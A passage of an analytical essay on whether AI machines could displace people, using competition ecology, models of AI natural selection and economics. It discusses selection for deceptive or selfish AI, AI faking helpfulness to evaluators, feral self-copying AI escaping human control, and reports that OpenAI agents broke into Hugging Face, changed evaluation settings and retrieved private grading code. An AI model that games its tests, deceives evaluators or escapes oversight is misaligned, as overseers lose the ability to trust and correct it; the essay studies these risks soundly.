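Ugo Bardi, who writes about limits to growth, expects machines to leave most of the Earth to people. In *The Limits to AIs*, he admits that people could be "paneled out", or displaced by solar panels, but argues that panels work best in deserts, where few people live. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people, including wet tropical forests and regions with persistent cloud. Trees compete with grass for light but can't grow above the treeline, where grass survives. Bardi thinks a similar boundary could separate machines from people.

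Kauf's (2026) presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI*, looks at 21 large AI data centres that companies are building in the United States, and finds that all but two lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city of at least 100,000 people. This may be because they need to be near power lines, workers and customers. An industry without human workers or customers would have less reason to stay close to cities, so the pattern is evidence of competition with people in the next few years, but only weak evidence about a fully automated industry.

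The larger problem is that a growing industry would eventually fill the deserts, so a preference for empty places protects people only if growth stops or moves off the planet. Solar farms across the entire Sahara would produce about 90 terawatts, four and a half times present energy use. An industry that had filled the Sahara would need twice that area after one more doubling and four times after two. The oceans could supply about 3,600 terawatts, but panels over most of the sea would shade the plankton that feed the fish.

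Companies are already planning to move computing into orbit. In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as AI data centres. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX mentioned progress towards a civilisation able to use all the Sun's energy in its application. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rival rocket company.) Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. A panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre almost continuously, about seven times Bardi's figure for the best sites on the ground. If the satellites send down only data, nearly all their waste heat stays in space.

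Zhu and Zhu warn that computers are hard to cool in a vacuum, because heat can leave only as radiation, and that large orbital data centres would need radiators of several square kilometres. But a gigawatt data centre would need more area for solar panels (about 3.7 square kilometres at 20% efficiency) than for radiators (about 0.8 square kilometres, if they gave off heat from both sides at 60°C). They also point out that rockets release heat. A rocket like SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 500 megajoules of methane for each kilogram it carries, but a satellite that generated 100 watts per kilogram would produce that much energy in two months.

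Cost and materials are harder problems. All the mines and factories that can supply the chips, panels and rockets are on Earth, so every satellite adds to industry on the ground until machines can mine the Moon or the asteroids. Orbit might later give machines far more energy than Earth could, but they would still have to decide how much of the sunlight passing through their orbits to leave for the people below.

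## Does ecology say that a stronger competitor drives out a weaker one?

Under the principle of competitive exclusion, when two species live on the same limited resource in the same way, the better competitor is expected to eliminate the other eventually, even if its advantage is slight. Competitors have caused few of the extinctions on record, and the principle is much too narrow to imply that any overlap between solar farms and wheat fields might eventually end in human extinction. Moravec assumed something of the kind when he predicted that people would lose a competition with robots.

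### Gause's test tubes

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Georgy Gause tested the principle on two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled animals that eat bacteria. He put 20 animals of each species into a tube with five cubic centimetres of salt water. Each day he changed the water and added a fixed ration of bacteria. He also removed a tenth of the liquid each day to count the animals in it, and did not put them back.

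Each species, when kept alone, multiplied until food ran short. On the smallest ration, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. Doubling the ration roughly doubled both volumes, which confirmed that food was the limit. When the two species shared a tube, they were eating the whole ration by the fifth day. After that, *P. aurelia* increased at the expense of *P. caudatum* until only *P. aurelia* was left.

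*P. aurelia* was stronger only under some conditions. The bacteria in these tubes gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. In later experiments without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster and had the advantage when the outcome depended on using food quickly, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. A third species, *P. bursaria*, did not drive out *P. caudatum*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure based on Gause's work, explains that *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast cells, while the other two fed mainly on floating bacteria. Ecologists would say it had a different niche, meaning the set of resources a species uses and the conditions it lives in.

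### The survival condition

Vito Volterra published equations for this kind of contest in 1926, and Gause rewrote them in a form that he could fit to his counts. For people and machines they would be

dH/dt = rH(K − H − aM) / K

dM/dt = sM(L − M − bH) / L

H is the number of people, M is the number of machines, and dH/dt and dM/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. The growth rates r and s are how fast each population would grow, per member, if it had unlimited room. K is the number of people the environment could hold without machines, and L is the number of machines it could hold without people. The harm per machine, a, is the number of human places that one machine takes up, and b is the number of machine places that one person takes up. The expression in each bracket is the room that remains for that population, which shrinks when the expression is negative.

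When machines have filled the environment (M = L) and only a handful of people are left (H is close to zero), the bracket in the first equation is approximately K − aL. If aL is less than K, the survivors can multiply. People therefore persist if the harm per machine, times the number of machines the environment can hold, is less than the number of people it can hold. Bovier and Kraut (2026) prove in *Stochastic individual-based models* that, apart from exact ties, two types coexist only if each can grow from small numbers when the other has filled the environment.

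As an example, consider an environment that could support 10 billion people, and a harm of 0.2 per machine. A machine would do that much harm by taking a fifth of the cropland that feeds an average person, or about 400 square metres. Solar panels on that land would supply about four kilowatts, enough for a humanoid robot and a share of the factories and computers it depends on.

If the environment can hold 40 billion machines and each takes 0.2 of a human place, together they take 8 billion of the 10 billion human places, so people persist. If people take up no room that the machines need, the machines reach their full number and only 2 billion people remain. An ecologist would call this coexistence, even though the machines have taken four fifths of the human places.

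If the environment can hold 100 billion of the same machines, they take 20 billion places, twice as many as there are, and the human population falls towards zero. The machines are no cleverer than before and each does the same harm, but there are more of them. If they moved three quarters of their panels from farmland to empty desert, each would take 0.05 of a place, and 5 billion people could live alongside all 100 billion machines.

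Intelligence doesn't appear in the equations, but it could change their parameters. Clever machines might find the energy to run more machines, which would raise L, or find a way to run without farmland, which would lower a.

The order of arrival can matter too. People already fill the Earth, and machines can't spread from small numbers if bK is greater than L. In the example with 100 billion machines, each person would have to keep out more than ten machines. People might do that by refusing permits or cutting off power, and whichever side was already established would then remain. The defence would fail if machines became numerous before people used it.

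The equations are a poor guide to how fast the weaker competitor would die out. Suppose that 100 billion machines appeared at once beside 8 billion people, and that the growth rate r was 2% a year. In the model, the last person would die after about 1,100 years, because a population shrinks at roughly the rate at which it could have grown. But people without food die within weeks. The slow decline would be more realistic if machines made children harder to afford but left existing people fed.

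### How the harm changes

Gause's own figures give neither species an advantage. The tube could hold 105 units of *P. aurelia* or 64 of *P. caudatum*. A unit of *P. aurelia* ate 0.61 times as much as a unit of *P. caudatum*, and 0.61 × 105 is about 64, so a full tube of either species ate the same amount. When two species eat the same food and nothing else separates them, the equations allow any mixture of the two. But Gause removed a tenth of the animals every day, which favored *P. aurelia* because it multiplied faster. It replaced its losses sooner and each time took a little of *P. caudatum*'s food as well.

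Repeated disasters could have the same effect on people and machines. If a war destroyed a third of each, a robot industry that doubled every year would recover in about seven months, but the world's population has never doubled in less than about 37 years.

The harm in Gause's tubes also changed as the populations grew. For the first day or two, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because the bacteria had been too dense for it. Gause put the harm at about −1 in those days and at 0.61 once food became scarce. Machines that raise crop yields also have a negative harm today, but that is weak evidence about what the harm would be if land ran short.

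One species can also harm another without eating its food. Gause grew two kinds of yeast that stop multiplying when too much alcohol builds up. One made so much alcohol that each unit of it slowed the other's growth about three times as much as a unit of the other's own kind did. With more air in the tubes, the ratio fell to 1.25. Similarly, a machine industry could occupy very little land and still do great harm if its waste heat ruined harvests.

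### What invaders have done

Competitive exclusion is hard to test in the wild, because an ecologist who finds two similar species living together can always look for a difference in their niches. Dozens of species of plankton, for example, share the same patch of sea and all live on sunlight and a few dissolved minerals. Species that people have carried to new places provide better evidence, because their introductions amount to thousands of unplanned experiments.

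Some of those experiments have helped drive native species extinct. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020), a review, reports that invaders were one listed cause in 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions, ahead of hunting, harvesting and farming. In 2016, Céline Bellard and colleagues had ranked them first for vertebrate extinctions. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* (2026) gives a much lower share of all extinctions, about 16%. The gap probably comes from how people count, since a United Nations-backed assessment in 2023 found that invaders were the only known cause of 16% of extinctions and played some part in 60%.

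The New York Times (2008) reported an analysis by the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines of every documented vertebrate extinction linked to an invading species. Introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four fifths of these extinctions, and Sax and Gaines found little sign that competition had caused any. The Nile perch, which people released into Lake Victoria in 1954 for food, wiped out native fish by eating them. Sax explained that a predator can eat its prey "everywhere it lives". A competitor usually leaves some places where the weaker species does better.

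Invasive species have done the most damage on islands, because many island species evolved without mammalian predators and cannot escape to other land. Invasive species caused 86% of extinctions on oceanic islands, according to *A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi* (2024). *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* (2016) found that rats, cats, pigs and the group containing weasels and mongooses accounted for most of the variation in where threatened vertebrates had disappeared from islands.

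Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, reviewed theory and data and concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss, predation or disease. In New Zealand, for example, about 2,000 introduced plant species now grow wild, roughly as many as there are native ones, but only three native plants are known to have died out.

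Competitors can still make a species rare. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* (2019) cites a study in which introduced fire ants cut the diversity of native ants by 70%. It also reports that zebra mussels sharply reduce the variety of native mussels and clams but increase the variety of other invertebrates. The zebra mussels do the most damage to the animals that live most like them, as the equations would predict.

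This record may understate the long-term effects of competition. Most introductions happened within the last few centuries, and a long-lived tree can survive for generations where its seedlings no longer can. The record is also hard to interpret. Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla argued in 2004 that much of the evidence blaming invaders was anecdotal, since invaders often arrive where farming or building is already destroying the habitat.

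Which part of the record applies to machines depends on how they would treat people. An AI that hunted people as rivals, even without needing them for food, would be like the rats and cats and could follow people to any refuge. Machines that only used the same land, for example by putting a solar farm on a wheat field, would be closer to habitat loss, which Davis contrasted with competition, than to the more reassuring case of the plants in New Zealand. An industry can clear and fence a whole field, without leaving the gaps in which a few native seedlings can take root among a rival grass.

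### Moravec's marsupials

Moravec's main example of exclusion was South America. In the passage Bill Joy quoted, Moravec wrote that marsupials filled the continent until the Isthmus of Panama rose and let in placental mammals from the north. He said the newcomers had slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, and eliminated almost all the marsupials in "only a few thousand years".

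South America's big meat-eating mammals were once the sparassodonts, close relatives of the marsupials. In 2013, Francisco Prevosti and colleagues compared their fossil record with that of the carnivores that arrived from the north. The sparassodonts were already in decline several million years ago and disappeared around three million years ago. For most of the time that the two groups overlapped, the only northern carnivores in South America were raccoon relatives that ate a mixed diet. Dogs and big cats, the supposed superior competitors, appear in the fossil record only after the sparassodonts had gone or nearly gone. Prevosti and colleagues concluded that the newcomers had probably filled a gap that already existed.

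Moravec was also wrong about which animals were involved. South America's sloths, armadillos and native hoofed animals were themselves placentals. More than a hundred species of marsupial, nearly all of them opossums, still live there, and one opossum species has spread north as far as Canada.

Northern mammals did better overall. Juan Carrillo and colleagues found in 2020 that mammals of South American origin died out at a higher rate during the exchange, and predation by the newcomers may be part of the reason. The fossil record is too patchy to rule out competition in every case, but it doesn't support the claim that superior competitors reliably drive inferior ones extinct within a few thousand years.

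Even an accurate account of the exchange would be a limited guide to machines. Ricciardi (2007) notes that species now invade new places at rates several orders of magnitude higher than in prehistory, and in every region at once. Ricciardi thinks we can still learn something from ancient exchanges about how native species resist invaders, but very little about how invasions combine with other pressures on the same species. A fast-growing machine industry would also emerge while farming and climate change were already straining the land.

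### What people have done to other species

Humans are the closest thing to a precedent for a species that outthinks all the others, and they have driven many other species extinct, mostly without meaning to. The first settlers of New Zealand, who numbered a few thousand at most, hunted nine species of moa, giant flightless birds, to extinction within about 150 years. Sailors and fur hunters killed the last Steller's sea cows by about 1768, 27 years after Europeans first described the animal. Both groups hunted for meat. Farmers and loggers have wiped out other species by clearing the land they lived on. Deliberate campaigns against a species, such as the bounties that Tasmania's government paid for dead thylacines, are rarer.

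This supports the claim that indifference is enough to cause extinction. But extinction has been unusual so far, with fewer than 100 of about 6,500 mammal species dying out since 1500. A steep fall in numbers is much more common. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that wild land mammals weigh about a seventh as much in total as they did before the extinctions of large animals that began some 50,000 years ago. Rollo writes that people have pushed many species "to the margins", which describes what has happened to most mammals better than extinction does.

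Large mammals fared worst in those early extinctions. About two thirds of the genera heavier than 44 kilograms disappeared, probably through some mixture of hunting and climate change. Large animals breed slowly, so they can't replace heavy losses. Humans are also large and breed slowly, but they live on every continent, eat almost anything and can make clothes and shelter.

People have also kept some species alive on purpose. Hunters had killed the last wild European bison by 1927, and every one alive today descends from 12 captive animals. People have prevented several extinctions by removing invasive mammals from islands, according to the review of fencing in Hawaii. These rescues happened because people wanted the animals to survive, and most cost little compared with what the rescuers could afford. They typically restored a species to a small part of its old range.

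### Where the comparison fails

Two species of *Paramecium* have almost the same body and so need almost the same things, and an invasive rat can live only where there is food for rats. Machines don't eat or breathe, and nothing forces them to be where people live. If they ran on desert sunlight or operated in orbit, the harm per machine could be close to zero, and people would persist however many machines there were.

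Machines could also be redesigned, by people or by other machines, faster than any species can adapt. In Gause's equations, the harm and the two capacities are fixed, but a machine industry might change all three within months, even without natural selection. This makes refuges less dependable. Native plants survive on a cold or stony hillside because their rivals can't grow there, and the rivals may need thousands of years to evolve the ability. The cloudy regions that Bardi expects machines to leave to people would protect them only until the machines had a better source of power than solar panels.

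No invading species has changed its surroundings as quickly as machines could. Cane toads, released in Queensland in 1935, took more than 70 years to reach Western Australia, and they did not change the climate. A machine industry that doubled every year could overheat the planet within two decades. Ecologists have recorded nothing comparable on islands or in test tubes, so the rarity of extinction by competition is weak evidence that people would survive competition with machines.

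People have an advantage over other native species because, for now, they decide how many machines to build and where to put them. In the example with 100 billion machines, people would survive if a law kept enough panels off farmland to bring the harm below 0.1 per machine, as long as somebody could still enforce the law.

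## Would natural selection produce machines that compete with people?

Natural selection could lead machines to take resources even if no designer wanted it and no machine had worked out that resources are useful. If some programs spread faster than others, and new programs resemble the ones they came from, any trait that helps a program spread will become more common. Seizing computing power might help a program spread, but so might pleasing customers. Which of these traits becomes more common depends largely on who decides which programs to copy.

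In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that writers on AI catastrophe pay so little attention to evolution. Natural selection has a long record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, while instrumental convergence rests on disputed assumptions about how intelligence relates to motives. But Boudry doubts that today's AI systems are evolving in a way that would make them selfish.

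### Three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, they must resemble the individuals they came from, and some variants must leave more successors than others. These conditions don't require DNA or even life.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different systems. They make new ones by adjusting old ones or imitating rivals, and even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. They also copy successful systems more than failed ones. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft built a replacement on the same technology as Chrome, a rival browser.

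AI systems do seem to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but so do harmless things such as bread recipes. Hendrycks's more important claim is that selection will favour selfish AI. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first can, plus commit some profitable crimes, so the rival will tend to win and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an AI that is hard to remove from a company's daily operations will outlast one that is easy to switch off.

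Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety, since developers repeatedly accepted less understanding of their systems in return for better performance. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero learned to play by practising against itself, and language models later developed abilities that nobody had planned.

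This shows that competition can override one kind of safety, but it is much weaker evidence that machines will grow more selfish. AlphaZero is harder to inspect than Deep Blue but no more likely to resist being switched off. The example of the two companies also assumes weak policing. If courts fined the rival more than its agent's crimes earned, other companies would copy the law-abiding agent.

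### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich argue that he uses "natural selection" in two senses, sometimes for any process that meets Lewontin's conditions and sometimes only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has made many dogs meek and obedient, because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from mating. Selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, and no breeder stopped that trait from spreading.

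Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, since companies decide which models to develop, sell and retire. Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't make AI systems safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could likewise breed AI systems to kill.

They also deny that market competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators punish carelessness. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

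That comparison depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. The people who die in a plane crash are mostly the airline's customers, but people who lost their farmland to a robot industry might never have bought anything from it, in which case customers' preferences would do little to protect them.

Obedient creatures can crowd others out too. Cattle and sheep have remained under human control for thousands of years, yet grazing takes up about a quarter of the world's ice-free land, and much of that land once fed wild animals. Machines that do exactly what their owners want could also displace people who don't own any.

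### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), makes a similar distinction but reaches a more alarming conclusion. In its "breeder" scenario, people set the goals and control which systems reproduce. In its "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and selection favours whatever survives there.

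Müller and colleagues give Tierra as one example of ecosystem evolution. In this computer world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody scored the programs, and some evolved into parasites that lived off the others, followed by parasites of those parasites. Tierra was sealed off from other computers, but Müller and colleagues think some current AI methods are slowly moving towards the same kind of evolution. One of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version to decide whether to keep it.

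Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. He is right, but the tests select only for coding, so any trait that doesn't affect the scores could spread unnoticed.

Müller and colleagues doubt that domestic animals are a good guide to AI. A cow bred for more milk is no harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which is what gives people control over cows. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That is weak reassurance about more general systems because, as Boudry and Friederich also point out, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build systems that have one.

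The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that even if the original developer selects for docility, social media platforms may later select for addictiveness and criminals for skill at hacking. Boudry replies that selection by many different users is still selective breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different aims bred many kinds of crops and dogs, so AI users with different aims should make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish. That seems right, but a single dangerous type could do great harm.

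### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these objections into a letter to PNAS. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argued that even breeding can go wrong, because testers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, and tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Deceptive systems might also manipulate people into giving them the means to reproduce. Models had already copied themselves in tests. This ability had not evolved, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Since the worst outcome is the collapse of human society, they wanted regulation before the danger became obvious.

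In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that breeders have nearly always judged animals by their behaviour and appearance, because nobody understood genes. He also warned that precaution can cause deaths, as when opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. A moth's disguise helps it survive to reproduce, but he argued that a language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

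This last claim is too strong. If a model hides its mistakes and users rate it more highly as a result, the developer has a reason to build the next version the same way. Hendrycks had already described this problem, noting that people who train AI can reward only what they believe to be true.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a separate letter to PNAS, proposed checking for five things that together would let an AI system "become a lineage":

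- It can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its memory, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has some way of producing variants, such as rewriting itself.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores or sales.
- It can reach outside resources, such as rented computers or robots.

These checks would help show how close a system is to escaping its breeders. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could reach outside resources, and their test scores could influence later training. But OpenAI still decided which models to build next.

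### If AI went feral

Domestic animals go feral when they escape and breed without human control. Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves freely in the wild would be similarly feral, dangerous and very hard to eradicate. Each attempt would remove the systems that were easiest to find and leave the best hidden to multiply, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose, and he supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of them works.

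Szathmáry and Boudry disagree about how bad feral AI would be. Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". Boudry expects a long arms race instead, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

Neither comparison is very reassuring. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because the viruses copy themselves without mutating, so their failure to take over is weak evidence about programs that do evolve. Parasites usually spare their hosts partly because they can't live without them, but feral machines wouldn't need people if they could build and repair their own hardware. Boudry acknowledges that humans exterminated several large mammals, but argues that feral AI would face domesticated AI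 working for people. That defence would require the domesticated systems to be loyal and at least nearly as capable as the feral ones.

One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI might also, for a while, keep the habits its makers bred into it. How long it kept them would depend on whether they still helped it spread.

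### A model of AI that depends on people

Samuel Butler thought machines would treat people kindly for as long as they depended on them. Lo and Zhao asked whether natural selection would produce that kindness and found that dependence is not enough. Helpfulness spreads only if people also favour the systems that help them. Suppose one family of AI systems spends effort keeping people healthy, and healthier people build more power stations. All the AI families can use the electricity, but only one spent effort to produce it, so that family falls behind unless people favour it.

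Lo and Zhao's model follows lineages, families of AI copies that share training and infrastructure. Each cycle of training and use lasts three months to a year. During a cycle, an aligned copy spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends all of its resources on making more copies. Each lineage passes on *f*, the fraction of its copies that are aligned.

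The copies have so much in common that a single fault can disable all of them, and such a failure has probability *p* in each cycle. People then restore each aligned copy with probability *s* and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage may also restore some copies itself, and *a* is its capacity to do this divided by people's capacity. Some lineages grow faster than others and eventually outnumber them, even though the copies don't plan or care about anything.

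If people offer no reward except restoration, and favour aligned copies at least slightly, the aligned share of the fastest-growing lineage is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is greater than one. Lo and Zhao call the three terms the hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of alignment as insurance against failures. Leakage is the effect of people restoring self-directed copies by mistake, and substitution is the effect of the lineage's own repairs.

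Suppose failures happen in 2% of cycles (*p* = 0.02), alignment uses a tenth of a copy's resources (*c* = 0.10), people never restore the wrong copies (*s* = 1), and the lineage can't repair itself (*a* = 0). Leakage and substitution are then zero, so the aligned share is 0.02/0.10, or 0.20.

An aligned share of 0.20 does best because it balances losses from failures against slower copying in normal cycles. Fifty cycles include one failure on average. A fully aligned lineage survives the failure intact but produces 10% fewer copies in each of the 49 normal cycles, which leaves it at 0.6% of the size it would have reached without either loss. A lineage with one fifth of its copies aligned loses the other four fifths in the failure. But it produces only 2% fewer copies in each normal cycle, so it ends at 7.4%, about 13 times as large as the fully aligned lineage. A lineage with no aligned copies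 dies out at the first failure.

Self-repair weakens the incentive to help. With these numbers the formula becomes *f* = 0.20 − 0.98*a*, which reaches zero when *a* is about 0.204, so selection would no longer favour helping people once machines could do about a fifth as much repair as people could. Human error has a similar effect. Even if the machines could not repair themselves, the share would fall to zero when *s* was below about 0.86.

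Some alignment may still be too little for people to survive. In the model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and both effects strengthen as machines become more numerous relative to people. If people need an aligned share of 0.15, the machines' capacity for self-repair must stay below about 5.1% of human capacity. Above that, people eventually die out if the machines can outgrow them without help. Between about 5% and 20%, selection still favours some helpful machines, but too few for people to survive.

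Machines may need very little self-repair to outgrow people. A lineage that saved only 1% of its copies in each failure could recover by growing about 10% in each normal cycle, because failures are so rare.

### How helpfulness disappears

Machines could pass these thresholds without getting better at repairing themselves. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, a growing machine population leaves less human help for each one. Lo and Zhao call this dilution. Suppose the machines' own repair capacity starts at 1% of what people can do for each copy. When there are about five times as many machines, this figure passes 5%, the threshold at which people begin to lose out in the long run. When there are about twenty times as many, selection no longer favours any alignment.

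Machines could also repair themselves. In the example, a lineage that devotes 1% of its output to helping people can have 10% of its copies aligned, and people will restore those copies after a failure. If devoting the same 1% to its own repair systems would restore more copies than people would, selection favours dropping the service to people entirely. The change is abrupt because any mixture of the two would then grow more slowly than self-repair alone.

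People might undermine the arrangement as well. Working out which systems have been helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits when someone does it. Lo and Zhao assume that some people inherit a tendency to check and others don't. If everyone benefits equally, those who don't check avoid that effort and have more surviving children, so checking dies out. People then restore helpful and unhelpful systems alike, and alignment disappears. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

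A tendency to check AI systems seems unlikely to be inherited in this way, and any such change would take many generations. Free riding between companies seems more plausible, since a company that skips expensive evaluations can, within a few years, undercut one that pays for them. But the model doesn't include governments, which could pay for the evaluations out of taxes, as they do for food inspectors.

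Human extinction doesn't follow if the machines can't repair themselves. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer machines, so each failure destroys a larger part of the machine population. Fewer machines do less harm, and people can recover. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the aligned share stayed at 0.20, below the 0.32 that people needed. The human population fell until the machine population collapsed, then grew again.

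This would give people the protection Butler described, but through the machines' collapse rather than their kindness. Lo and Zhao proved that the human population can't keep shrinking towards zero in this case, but in their model it can still fall to any fraction of its original size, however small. A real population reduced that far might be too small and scattered to recover.

When machines can partly restore themselves, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with human repair capacity rising as the population grew. In 52% of the runs, alignment passed the level people needed within ten human generations. Early failures helped people by slowing the machines down. One run that ended well for people had five failures in the first human generation, while one that ended badly had a single failure in that time.

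### What the result depends on

The model's most important assumption is that self-directed activity harms people, though Lo and Zhao don't specify what the harm is. If AI's influence can grow without limit, the required share of aligned machines is the harm done by a self-directed copy, divided by that harm plus the benefit from an aligned copy. A required share of 0.15 means that an aligned copy does nearly six times as much good as a self-directed copy does harm. If the good and the harm were equal, people would need a share of 0.5, far above the 0.20 that selection favours even with perfect targeting. If self-directed machines did no harm, people would need no aligned machines.

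The model can show how selection might make competition between machines and people worse, but not that they would compete at all. That depends on how much their needs overlap.

The example also assumes that people reward helpful machines only after a failure. If people also gave aligned copies extra resources between failures, worth 5% of a copy's normal output, the aligned share would double to 0.40. A 10% reward would fully offset what a copy gives up by helping, and selection would favour full alignment. Businesses already do something like this when they pay for useful AI. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of values with no self-repair. Alignment was high enough in 2.4% of them without rewards between failures, and in 36% with a 20% reward. They chose the ranges of values for illustration, so these percentages aren't forecasts.

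The example is also too hopeful because it assumes that each copy decides independently whether to help. Identical programs may well all act alike, and a lineage whose copies always acted together could not hedge by mixing the two kinds of behaviour. In the example, selection would then favour full alignment while self-repair was below about 0.6% of human capacity, and no alignment above that level.

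Selection might also be slow. In simulations where people no longer control which systems reproduce, the share of aligned systems typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to come close to its final level. At fifty cycles per human generation, that would be at least three centuries. If machines could train and deploy successors every day, it would take about two to six years.

### When AI systems design their successors

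Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that redesigned itself would be planning its own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But selection that isn't blind can still produce results that nobody intended. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each successor receives. A program's fitness in the model is the computing power it receives.

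Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. An AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with itself, and later generations might never return to the earlier design. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree in which the population can move only away from the root.

In such a tree, the programs with the highest fitness now may not have the most descendants in the long run. Suppose program A can run three copies of its successor, but each generation of A's line can run only half as many copies per program as the one before. Program B and all its descendants can each run two. In the second generation, A has 4.5 descendants on average and B has 4. In the third, A has about 3.4 and B has 8. Harris measures long-run success with a "lineage exponent", which is based on the average fitness of a program's descendants over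 many generations.

Without further assumptions, fitness can fall towards zero, because nothing guarantees that a program will design good successors. Fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies of itself. Whether high fitness is good for people depends on what they reward.

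Suppose evaluators give computing power to the AI that seems most useful. An honest system with an ability of 10 scores 10, while a system with an ability of 8 that can mislead the evaluators into adding 3 points scores 11. Harris shows that if deception adds to the score, selection favours both ability and deception. People would then be breeding AI partly for a trait they didn't want. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined computational task instead of by human judgement.

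Harsher punishment can make the problem worse. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping people uses up 10% of a copy's resources, faking helpfulness uses 15% and escaping human control uses 20%. Evaluators misjudge one copy in ten, and they punish copies that seem self-directed by reducing the number of successors they can have. Genuinely helpful copies do best only if the reduction is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, openly self-directed copies do better. Above it, fakers do better, because evaluators sometimes punish a helpful copy by mistake but never catch a faker.

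An objective test solves this only if the AI can't tamper with it. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, so a computer-generated score can be manipulated too. Harris's model also assumes that people keep control of the computing power. If AI systems could buy or seize their own, they would be feral, because people would no longer decide which ones had successors.

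## Could people lose land and food through ordinary markets?

AI systems that could buy their own computing power could also buy electricity and rent land. If they could outbid people for these, people might lose their farms and their food without anyone breaking a law. A standard economic reason to doubt this is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

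### What trade guarantees

Suppose that in an hour a robot can sew 20 shirts or assemble 20 radios, while a person can sew four shirts or assemble one radio. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up one radio for each shirt it sews, while the person gives up only a quarter of a radio. Both sides gain if the person sews, the robot assembles, and the person and the robot's owner trade two shirts for one radio. The person then gets two radios for an hour's work instead of one. The owner gets four shirts for two radios, when sewing those shirts would have taken the robot as long as assembling four radios.

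In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith used this principle to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at all of them. In Smith's example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of work as a doctor, or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

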